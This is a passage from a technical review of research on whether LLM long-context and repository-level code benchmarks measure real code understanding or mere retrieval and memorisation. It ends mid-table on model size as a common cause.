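In an early test of whether models can ignore names, *The Larger they are, the Harder they Fail* (2023) swapped the names of standard Python functions. Models failed to write correct code under the new definitions, and some became more confident in their wrong answers as model size increased. They followed the usual meaning of a name even though the program had redefined it.

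Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, changed names in the code of two benchmarks, ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. ClassEval contains classes (groups of related functions and data) with descriptive names. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming competition problems, where names are often single letters.

The models' first task was to summarise the code. On ClassEval, GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without the original names, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when the names were intact, but without them it only described how the program updated a grid. On LiveCodeBench, no model's summary score fell by more than 5.6 points.

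The losses on ClassEval show that models use names, as human programmers do. Inferring from names is mostly legitimate, and a human given the renamed game might also fail to recognise it. The scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own.

Predicting a program's output should not depend on the names in the code. Le and colleagues tested this with 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, running each five times. They replaced the names with neutral placeholders such as `var1`, strings that look alike, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, or misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on LiveCodeBench.

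| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Unrelated terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Le and colleagues attribute much of the loss to memorisation, with familiar names acting as cues that help a model recall a program and its output. However, misleading names lowered scores by only 0.6 to 5.5 points, while look-alike strings lowered them by 7.5 to 23.8. If models were relying on what the names mean, misleading names should have done the most harm. Look-alike strings make it harder to keep track of which variable is which, even for a reader who understands the code, so part of the drop is probably construct-irrelevant difficulty.

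Le and colleagues also tested for memorization more directly. They had GPT-4o write new inputs that would change the programs' outputs, then counted how often models still gave the old output. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 9 LiveCodeBench samples with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 3 with misleading names. DeepSeek V3 did so for no LiveCodeBench samples and for 2 ClassEval samples with the original names. An old output could occasionally result from an ordinary mistake, but the drop after renaming suggests that names helped Llama recall some answers. Nine samples are too few to account for a loss of almost 24 points.

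Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to whole repositories and newer models. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, rewords the issue, renames files and functions, reorders code within files and rewrites the code near the bug. It renames consistently, so if `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, "Query" can become "Ledger" elsewhere too. The software behaves as before, and the system changes the names in the model's commands and repairs back to the originals.

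With all four changes, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that three models solved fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. The share fell by 14.4 points for a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 issues with the strongest evidence of leakage. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

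A name like `LedgerSuite` is misleading as well as unfamiliar, so these losses might reflect confusion rather than an inability to recall memorized material. Chen and colleagues checked this by testing GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced its successes by about a quarter. A similar reduction here would have been only four or five issues, so the unchanged score alone is weak evidence against confusion.

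The number of actions the model took is more informative. The disguise increased the average by 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8 percent on the newer issues. If misleading names were the main problem, they should have slowed the model down on both. Familiarity with the older projects is a better explanation, although the two sets also differ in difficulty and in the projects they include.

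Most of the extra actions were spent searching and reading. In one Django example, the model submitted the same fix for both versions of the project, but it took 37 actions on the original and 217 on the disguised version, where it had lost a shortcut to the right file. A score that counts only successful repairs would be the same for both attempts.

### Removing the shared words

A model can pass an ordinary needle test by matching words. To prevent this, Modarressi and colleagues wrote the questions and needles in *NoLiMa* (2025) to share as few words as possible. One needle is a statement that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and its question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering it requires the background knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden.

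They tested 12 models that were supposed to handle at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 percent on short inputs to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. Removing the shared words also adds an inference, so a model might fail because it doesn't know where the opera house is. But GPT-4o's score on short inputs indicates that it knew the facts it needed, so the fall reflects trouble using them in a long input.

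Near-perfect scores on ordinary needle tests therefore depend partly on a surface cue. The evidence does not suggest that models memorised the test items, since a model cannot have learned from training which character the researchers placed next to the opera house. It did learn from training that the opera house is in Dresden, but the question requires it to use that fact to infer the answer.

A later version of the test separates finding the needle from answering the question. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), models have to cite the needle as evidence, in inputs of up to a million characters. Some inputs include a second sentence that contradicts common knowledge. An equivalent here would be a sentence that places the opera house in Paris. A model that still places it in Dresden is relying on its training instead of the text. The same check would work for code, using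 a repository with a function called `sort` that reverses a list.

Other researchers have made the wrong passages easier to mistake for the relevant one. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that distractors chosen by a search system lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, even though the relevant passage was always in the input. The gap grew with the number of distractors. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026), which used collections of up to 326 million tokens, found that telling similar passages apart was a bigger obstacle than length.

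These results bear on RepoQA, which hides names in its descriptions but leaves them in the code. To remove the cue completely, researchers would have to rename the functions and variables in the repository too. They would also need to test the renamed version on short inputs, as Modarressi and colleagues did, to distinguish models that cannot match a description to a renamed function even among five others from models that fail only among five hundred.

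## Real repositories: finding code, using it and repairing it

People who choose a model for software work want it to use code as well as find it. Researchers can separate the two steps by giving a model an oracle context, an input that contains exactly the files it needs. If search were the only difficulty, models would then get nearly everything right. Researchers can also let models search a repository themselves and check what they do with the code they find.

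### Predicting results with the right files

*RepoReasoner* started with 100 scientific Python projects. It ran each project's automated tests and recorded every file the program passed through. Only 15 projects passed all their tests and produced usable records, and 14 of those supplied items for the benchmark.

Each of its 858 output-prediction items is a line from a test with the expected result hidden. In one example, a test for a climate-modelling library sets up a grid of 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes, then checks the shape of the temperature data. The answer is (90, 180, 1). The test contains the 90 and the 180, but a model has to follow the call through other files or already know the library to get the final 1.

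Seven models predicted the results from either the oracle context or the files that BM25, a standard search method, ranked highest for sharing words with the test. The researchers also used a software tool to rewrite the tests with new inputs and new correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on a single attempt, with inputs of about 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Oracle context | BM25 files | Oracle context, rewritten tests | BM25 files, rewritten tests |
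|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6 | 54.1 | 58.8 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4 | 53.9 | 58.4 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.7 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 51.9 | 40.4 | 45.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.8 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 46.8 | 34.1 | 43.8 | 34.6 |

The oracle context raised scores by 8.5 to 14.8 points, so finding the files was part of the difficulty. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed 30.9 percent of the items with the oracle context, compared with 41.5 percent with the files BM25 retrieved, so better search would have prevented only about a quarter of its failures.

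Some of the remaining failures have little to do with understanding. The researchers sorted 200 wrong predictions by hand and found that 50.0 to 82.9 percent of the errors, depending on the model, were wrong values. In the rest, the model gave the right value in the wrong format or gave a variable's name instead of its value. For example, a model that writes `abc` without the quotation marks Python requires has worked out the result but fails the item. The researchers do not say how they handled tests whose files exceeded 10,000 tokens. If they cut the files short, the oracle context was sometimes incomplete.

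All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may score above 69.1 percent. The comparison between the two kinds of context is more likely to apply to newer models than the scores are.

*RepoReasoner* attributes the lower scores on rewritten tests to memorisation. However, the tool was instructed to design more complex tests, with edge cases and different types of data, so the new tests may just be harder. The BM25 results support the second explanation. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need the right files, so if memorisation explained the drop, rewriting the tests should lower scores at least as much when some of those files are missing. Yet scores fell by 3.0 to 8.8 points with the oracle context and by at most 2.5 points with the BM25 files. Harder tests would produce this pattern, because they would mainly lower the scores of models that had enough code to work out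 the original answer. Memory may still contribute, since seeing the right files might help a model recognise a test.

### Tracing a test through its files

The benchmark's other task, call-chain prediction, has 169 items. The model receives a test and about 20,000 tokens of code, and has to list the files the program passes through when the test runs. The benchmark measures precision, the share of listed files that are correct, and recall, the share of correct files that are listed. If the program passes through ten files and the model lists four of them and no others, precision is 100 percent and recall is 40 percent.

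Most of the stronger models produced results like this. When half of the input was relevant, Qwen3 235B had a precision of 83.6 percent and a recall of 37.2 percent. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-Mini were similar. Removing all the irrelevant files raised DeepSeek-R1's precision to 95.2 percent, but its recall was still only 35.7 percent. The researchers conclude that models recognise files that a test imports directly but lose track of the files that those files call.

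The design may partly explain the low recall. The paper describes the input as containing every file in the chain in one passage, but only a subset in another. If half of the files were missing, a model could get above 50 percent recall only by guessing the missing files' names from the code it had.

The comparison between models does not depend on this, because they all received the same inputs. Given only relevant files, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall of the files a program uses, at 55.8 percent, but DeepSeek-R1 was better at predicting what the program returns. Both abilities are part of understanding a repository.

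### Questions from developers

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding with 500 answered questions that developers asked each other on GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to a project. The questions cover 50 projects, which average about 380,000 lines of code. The benchmark avoids bug reports, which often contain error messages that point to the faulty file. Human reviewers rejected more than half of the candidate questions, mostly because a model could answer them without understanding the repository.

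Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each accepted answer into a checklist worth 10 points, 9 for technical facts and 1 for clarity, and later used the checklists to mark the models' answers. The checklists made marking more consistent. Over five rounds, a model's total varied by at most 5.2 percentage points, compared with up to 8.3 when the same judge gave general ratings.

Twenty models answered the questions as agents, using tools in a loop to search and read files before answering. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 62.7 percent of the points. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 62.1 percent and gave perfect answers most often, 27.5 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 earned 84.7 percent of the points for clarity but only 60.3 percent for facts, so a reader could easily mistake one of its wrong answers for a good one.

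Yang and colleagues then had another model sort the low-scoring answers of three leading models by type of failure. On average, the models failed to retrieve the relevant files in 18.9 percent of these cases, found the code but misread it in 32.7 percent, and gave vague or incomplete explanations in 28.2 percent. In another 15.8 percent, they proposed changes to the code instead of explaining it. The researchers checked only this last group by hand, so the other percentages are rough. Even so, retrieval could be the main problem only if the sorting model had heavily overcounted misreadings.

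One failure shows why finding the code was not enough. A user's program crashed on Windows because it tried to create a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut to a file, without the necessary permission. The user asked whether the developers could add a setting for where to save the log. GPT-5.2 explained how to add one, but the program would still have tried to create the link and crashed. The maintainer solved the problem by copying the file instead of linking to it. GPT-5.2 got no points for the facts, which is a little harsh, since it answered the question. But it failed to predict what its own change would do, and making that prediction is part of understanding code.

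Each checklist is based on a single accepted answer, so a model that gives a different but correct explanation can lose points. The best score of 62.7 percent may therefore be somewhat too low.

### Answering and repairing with up to a million tokens

*LongCodeBench* gives the model all the code in a single input of between 32,000 and a million tokens, with no search tools. One part has 443 multiple-choice questions about whole repositories. The other has 600 bugs to repair, and its inputs combine an oracle context (the files that developers changed in the real fix) with distractors (random files from the same project).

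GPT-4 generated the questions from closed GitHub issues. General knowledge of programming was enough to answer 64 percent of them, so the researchers removed these and any others that GPT-4 could answer without the repository. A newer model's training data may cover projects that GPT-4's didn't, so the newer model would need its own test without the repository.

The table compares four models on the shortest inputs and on the longest that each could take.

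| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Questions, shortest (%) | Questions, longest (%) | Repairs, shortest (%) | Repairs, longest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 72.6 | 80.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 75.2 | 69.8 | 23 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 million | 66.4 | 76.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 256,000 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 29 | 3 |

With a million tokens of code, GPT-4.1 answered 80 percent of the questions correctly but repaired 2 percent of the bugs. A buyer who saw only the question scores might conclude that it works well at that length.

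The two scores are not directly comparable. Random guessing gets 25 percent of the questions right but almost never repairs a bug. The repair task also requires a patch, a file in a strict format that gives the line number of every change. GPT-4.1 repaired only 1 percent of the bugs on the shortest inputs, where the older GPT-4o repaired 11 percent. This suggests that GPT-4.1 had trouble with the format or the instructions as well as with the code. (The paper's text says that GPT-4.1 repaired nothing, but its table gives 1 or 2 percent at every length.)

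The effect of length is also hard to isolate, because each length has different questions and bugs. There are only 50 questions at a million tokens, so the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4.1's score of 80 percent runs from about 67 to 89 percent. Its apparent improvement with length could easily be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 29 to 3 repairs out of 100 is too large to be due to chance, but the bugs in the longer inputs may have been harder.

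*Putting It All into Context* (2025) avoids this problem by using the same tasks at every length. The files that needed changing came first in the input, followed by other files from the repository in order of relevance. As the input grew from 100,000 to a million tokens, the share of tasks the model solved on its first attempt fell from 39 to 31 percent. With eight attempts, it fell from 53 to 47 percent. The model had the right files in the same place every time, so missing files cannot explain the drop. The added files made the task harder, either by distracting the model or by making the input longer.

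### Whether agents use what they find

Most coding agents never receive a whole repository. They search for a word, open part of a file, decide what to read next and eventually submit a patch. *ContextBench* (2026) measures the steps before the patch. It has 1,136 repair tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Each was chosen because few agents had solved it or because it required changes in several distant places.

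For each task, experienced programmers started from the real fix and marked the code that someone would need to produce it. As a check, GPT-5 had five attempts at the repair with only the marked code. If all five failed, other annotators repeated the work, and the annotators then agreed on a final version. The marked code therefore approximates an oracle context for each task.

The researchers recorded every piece of code that an agent opened. Before submitting its patch, the agent also had to list the code that it had used. Evidence drop is the share of the marked code that the agent opened but left off its list:

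Evidence drop = 1 − (marked code on the list ÷ marked code opened)

Suppose the annotators mark 100 lines, and an agent opens 80 of them but lists only 60. Its evidence drop is 1 − 60/80, or 25 percent. The table shows results for four models, all using the same simple agent, on 500 of the tasks. Recall and precision compare the agent's final list with the marked lines.

| Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Evidence drop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
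|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 19.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 17.9 | 47.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 36.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left out more than 40% of the marked code they had opened, and they solved the fewest tasks. *ContextBench* concludes that agents often find the right code and then fail to use it.

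That conclusion relies on the agents' own lists, which might omit functions that shaped the patch or include ones that made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed little code, but most of it was relevant, so it may have applied a stricter standard for what counts as used. To test whether a passage mattered, researchers could remove it from the agent's history and have the agent write the patch again.

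A comparison of five agents, all using GPT-5, raises doubts about search as a measure of repair, whether or not the lists are complete. The simplest agent, mini-SWE-agent, used ordinary shell commands and had the highest recall, at 60.6 percent. It solved 47.2 percent of the tasks. OpenHands, a more elaborate agent, had a recall of 47.2 percent and solved 49.0 percent of the tasks. OpenHands' lead of nine tasks out of 500 could be chance, but mini-SWE-agent's much higher recall did not give it a large advantage in repairs.

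Individual cases show what can go wrong after a successful search. In one task, the web framework Django ignored time-zone settings for several kinds of database. The agent OpenHands searched for a function name that occurs only in the code for one of them, MySQL. It then reproduced the bug in a different database, SQLite, and saw SQLite's folder in a list of files. But it repaired only the MySQL code, despite this evidence that the bug was elsewhere too.

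In another case, the agent Prometheus retrieved two parts of a class but not the part that shows what kind of input the class accepts. The resulting patch broke 26 tests. Understanding the code might have prevented this search failure, because a programmer would normally check how to create an object before creating it. Search and understanding are hard to separate in an agent because what it understands so far determines what it looks for next.

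*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) includes tasks that an ordinary needle test leaves out. In one, the model has to find the other files that a given change affects. In 50 of the 427 items, the repository has no relevant file, and in another 32, the researchers supply the wrong repository. A model that always returns its best match would fail these items, although it could score 100 percent on a test that always contains a needle. In a pilot with 45 items, the researchers also gave agents some files to start with. Agents selected files better and searched less afterward when they started with files from a search system than when they started with random files. They did considerably better still when they started with the correct files.

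### Repairing code with a short context

A long context window might still help an agent keep track of everything it has read. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You don't need long context* by limiting how much an agent could keep, partly because of cost. For three models they measured, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

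Their agent normally keeps its whole history in the input. In the experiment, when the history reached a set length, the agent had to summarize the facts it had established, its changes so far and its remaining plan, then start again with only the task and the summary, a process called compaction. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the full history and with compaction at two length limits. SWE-bench Multilingual has repair tasks in nine programming languages, and Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

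| Benchmark | Model | Full history (%) | 48,000-token limit (%) | 16,000-token limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 68.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT 5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 48.3 |
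| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 88.8 | 85.4 |

Neither model lost more than 2.2 points, even at 16,000 tokens. In the most extreme version, the agent wrote a new summary after every action. Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 70.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified and GPT 5.6 Sol solved 82.4 percent, even though the median task never required more than 8,000 tokens at once.

These results are less surprising given how short most of the histories were. On SWE-bench Verified, the median full history was 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol. With the 48,000-token limit, the median task involved no compaction, so chance may explain part of the improvement. SWE-bench Verified is also an awkward choice because models have memorised some of its fixes, and an agent that can recall which file to change needs to read and retain less.

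Smaller models sometimes lost much more. At the 16,000-token limit, Step 3.7 Flash fell from 70.0 to 56.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent. Belcak and colleagues attribute the second drop mostly to long-winded histories that left little room for progress between summaries. They also found that the best summaries kept the task, the plan and the facts needed for the remaining work, rather than a full account of what had happened. Choosing those facts is difficult, and a needle test does not measure the ability to do it.

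The experiment still weakens one argument for choosing a coding agent by its needle scores. If strong models repair code about as well with 16,000 tokens as with a full history, this kind of work does not require recall across a million tokens.

### Passing a needle test with a file search

Belcak and colleagues made the same change to tests with long inputs. In the ordinary version, the model received the whole text. In the changed version, the text was in files, and the model could read short passages or use commands such as `grep`, which prints every line that contains a given word or pattern. Compaction was available if the model read too much.

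The table shows results for three needle-style tests and two sets of harder questions. RULER consists mostly of retrieval tasks, while BABILong also requires simple inferences. The questions in AA-LCR and LongBench v2 are about real documents, and answering them generally requires more than finding one statement.

| Test | GPT 5.6 Sol, whole text (%) | GPT 5.6 Sol, file search (%) | Claude Opus 4.5, whole text (%) | Claude Opus 4.5, file search (%) |
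|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle In A Haystack | 80.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 65.5 | 96.4 | 62.5 | 95.7 |
| BABILong | 70.7 | 94.0 | 67.1 | 92.0 |
| AA-LCR | 82.0 | 83.0 | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 70.8 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 67.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5's low scores with the whole text may reflect its context window of 200,000 tokens rather than poor recall, since the needle-style tests include inputs of 500,000 tokens or more. GPT 5.6 Sol's results are easier to interpret because its window is just over a million tokens. File search raised its scores by 20 to 31 points on the needle-style tests, but by less than 2 points on the other two. This difference would make sense if file search helps most when a single word leads to the answer, but the needle-style tests also had some of the longest inputs, so length may explain part of it.

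Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect needle scores to words shared by the questions and needles. To find Kamradt's sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco, for example, an agent can search for "San Francisco" and read the line that comes back. The search program scans the whole document, while the model receives perhaps a hundred tokens. A correct answer then shows that the model chose a useful search term and understood one sentence, but not how well it uses a long input.

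The construct has therefore changed, although the text, question and answer are the same. The test measures the model's own retrieval when the whole text is in the input, but with file search it measures how well the model and its tools find information together. The second ability is also worth measuring, and is closer to how people use manuals. Choosing a search term can even require knowledge, as it did for the schoolchildren who thought of looking up climate to learn about food shortages. But a developer can't use a score from one version as evidence of the ability that the other measures.

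Code tests also change when a model can use tools. GPT-4o did poorly on LongCodeU's task of listing every function in a long input, but an agent could get a complete list by running a short program. In RepoQA, an agent could search the code for likely words and open only a few candidates, because the functions keep their original names. If the names were uninformative and there were no comments, the agent would have to read many more functions to find the right one. Predicting what the function returns would remain just as hard, unless the agent could also run the code.

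### What developers say about long-context scores

Some developers still treat needle scores as evidence of how well a model works with code. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (April 2026) reports results from a version of Kamradt's test with inputs of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Average recall ranged from 91.8 to 98.1 percent across models. The card says these results show that its best model is suitable for "multifile codebase analysis", legal review and long research projects. It also warns that contrived insertions can create artefacts and limit what the test reveals about practical work.

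The warning is right, and it undermines the recommendation. The ability to retrieve inserted sentences from long inputs is useful for analysing a codebase but far from sufficient. Correct answers about how several files work together would be better evidence that a model can analyse one.

The size of the context window is easy to find for models released in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a million tokens for that model, released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with examples of finished work, including software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed. Finished migrations are more relevant than a needle score to a buyer of a coding agent, but a few successes don't establish a success rate, or show how much of the window the model needed and how much of the searching its tools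 did.

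## Correlations between benchmark scores

Developers who cite a needle-in-a-haystack score as evidence that a model can analyse a codebase assume that models that are good at retrieval are also good at understanding code. Researchers can check this by giving many models both kinds of test and correlating the scores. But the scores can correlate for reasons other than a shared ability, so a single correlation is hard to interpret.

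### The matrix of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed comparing several correlations at once. They called each test a "trait-method unit" because its scores reflect both a trait (their word for a construct) and the method of measuring it. Scores on two multiple-choice tests may correlate partly because some test-takers are good at multiple choice. To separate the two influences, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by the same two or more methods.

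For code, the traits could be locating code and understanding it. The methods could be synthetic tests, which researchers construct, and natural tests, which they take from real projects. In the synthetic tests, a model might find a function among unrelated ones and predict the output of a computer-generated function. In the natural tests, it might find the code that a bug report is about and answer a developer's question about how a project works. The correlations in this table are invented.

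| | Locating, synthetic | Understanding, synthetic | Locating, natural | Understanding, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating, synthetic | (.90) | | | |
| Understanding, synthetic | .40 | (.88) | | |
| Locating, natural | .65 | .25 | (.85) | |
| Understanding, natural | .22 | .60 | .42 | (.86) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a test's results agree when it is repeated. The next highest values should be the correlations between tests that measure the same construct by different methods. Here they are .65 for locating and .60 for understanding, which is convergent evidence.

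Those two values should exceed the correlations between tests that share neither construct nor method (.22 and .25). They should also exceed the correlations between tests of different constructs by the same method (.40 and .42), which is a stricter requirement because a shared method raises correlations. Both comparisons provide discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the correlations between constructs to follow the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this requires a third construct, such as repairing code.

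A buyer who infers from a synthetic needle score that a model understands real projects is relying on a correlation of .22, the lowest in the table. If it were .85, the needle score would predict understanding well. But if all the other correlations were also about .85, the table would give no evidence that the tests measure two different abilities.

Real matrices are seldom this tidy. In one from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reprint, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated .74, while the ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The correlations depended far more on the method than on the trait. In another, from 1936, three tests of "social intelligence" correlated between .23 and .31 with each other and between .29 and .48 with tests of general mental alertness, so there was no sign that social intelligence was a separate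 ability.

### Needle scores and other long-context tasks

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of long-context task, none involving code. For 35 of the models, it measured how well scores on synthetic tasks predicted scores on realistic ones, such as summarising legal documents, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. It used Spearman correlations, which compare the models' rankings rather than their exact scores. The original needle test did not correlate above .8 with any realistic task, and no synthetic task had an average correlation above .8.

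Yen and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic tasks predict real-world performance poorly. Their standard is demanding, since psychologists would usually consider a correlation of .8 strong. The scores of individual models are better evidence for their conclusion. The table shows the seven models for which they report scores on needle tests and on two realistic tasks, ranking passages by relevance and answering questions with correct citations.

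| Model | Needle test | Ranking passages | Answering with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100.0 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2 57B | 36.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Five of the seven models have perfect needle scores, but their citation scores range from 2.4 to 44.3. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 57B have almost the same needle score, but Gemini is the best of the seven at ranking passages and Qwen2 is the worst.

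The correlation is weak partly because most of the models scored close to 100 or close to zero on the needle test, and a test cannot rank models that get the same score. Small differences near the top are mostly noise. Suppose a needle test has 100 items and the models' true accuracies average 99 percent, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of half a point. Chance alone would give each score a standard deviation of about one point. Only about 20 percent of the variance in scores would reflect real differences between models, so the test's reliability would be .20.

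A test's expected correlation with any other measure can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, in this case .45. Even if locating and understanding were perfectly correlated, the scores would therefore correlate only weakly. If the true accuracies instead averaged 70 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability would be about .83 and the limit .91.

The six large models in Štorek and colleagues' position experiment all copied functions almost perfectly, so correlating their copying scores with their output-prediction scores would reveal very little about how closely the two abilities are related.

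### Harder needle tests

Researchers can restore the spread in scores by making the test harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) consider many long-context tests saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. They asked models to find short runs of words in long lists, such as five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, did well on several of the basic versions, but accuracy fell sharply on harder ones.

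In one change, Jain and Velingker asked for every run that met the conditions instead of any one. Each list still contained only one such run, so the correct answer stayed the same. Most models became much less accurate, but Opus improved considerably. Rewording a question can therefore change how the models rank, which can change the test's correlation with other benchmarks.

A harder needle test can also correlate strongly with realistic tasks. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, inserted labelled questions into long documents and had models find and answer particular ones. Scores ranged from about 5 to 74 percent. Across 11 models, the scores correlated at .95 with average performance on three benchmarks of realistic long-context tasks.

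The wider spread probably explains part of the difference from HELMET's result. But the new test also requires a model to answer the right question after finding it. If the test therefore measures more of what the realistic tasks require, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on those tasks.

A test of multi-step calculation and a test of ignoring misleading passages each correlated .94 with the realistic benchmarks. This is good convergent evidence, but it raises a further doubt, because the needle test predicted hardly better than these two tests, which are meant to measure quite different skills. A test of logical relations correlated .77, and two existing synthetic tests correlated .70 and .17. With 11 models, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for the .17 runs from roughly −.5 to .7.

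### Agreement between test formats

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their designers wanted to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks that could not rank models reliably, then compared correlations within and between the groups.

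Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often correlated as strongly with each other as with benchmarks from their own group. Desai and colleagues checked this with the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether assuming two abilities predicted a model's answers better than assuming one. They scored the predictions by how often a correct answer received a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one. Assuming two abilities improved this score by .011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by .016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks were therefore no more distinct from knowledge benchmarks than from each other.

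The method can detect when benchmarks measure different abilities. Some benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and others test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, and assuming two abilities rather than one improved the predictions by .062.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agreed because of their subject or their scoring, using the groups that included several formats: multiple choice, exact answer, and free response graded by a language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject, with coefficients of .275 and .138. When they divided the formats only into those graded by a language model and all others, sharing a subject no longer predicted higher agreement.

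Tests of locating code usually differ in format from tests of understanding it. RepoQA scores a copied function by its similarity to the original, RepoProbe uses a language model to grade explanations, and LongCodeBench uses multiple-choice questions. A low correlation between RepoQA and RepoProbe could therefore come from the difference in scoring as easily as from a difference between locating and understanding.

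Other researchers have applied Campbell and Fiske's matrix to language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses it to compare two personality questionnaires that models filled in about themselves. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a version in which the methods are direct questions, paraphrases and questions in another language.

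None of these studies, nor RepoQA, LongCodeU or the other code benchmarks, fills in the matrix for locating and understanding code. Published scores provide only parts of it. For example, the six large models' scores on CRUXEval and on SemTrace without distractors have a Spearman correlation of .77, but with so few models the confidence interval runs from about −.1 to .97. Both tests also ask for the output of a short function. Campbell and Fiske reserved "validity" for agreement between methods that are as different as possible, so in their terms the agreement between these two tests is closer to reliability than to validity.

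### Size as a common cause

Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, so reasoning and knowledge may correlate mainly because some models are better at nearly everything. Size is one reason some models are better overall, as Xiao and colleagues' results for three versions of Qwen 2.5 illustrate.

| Parameters | Needle test (%) | Misleading passages (%) | Combining sources (%) | Multi-step calculation (%) |
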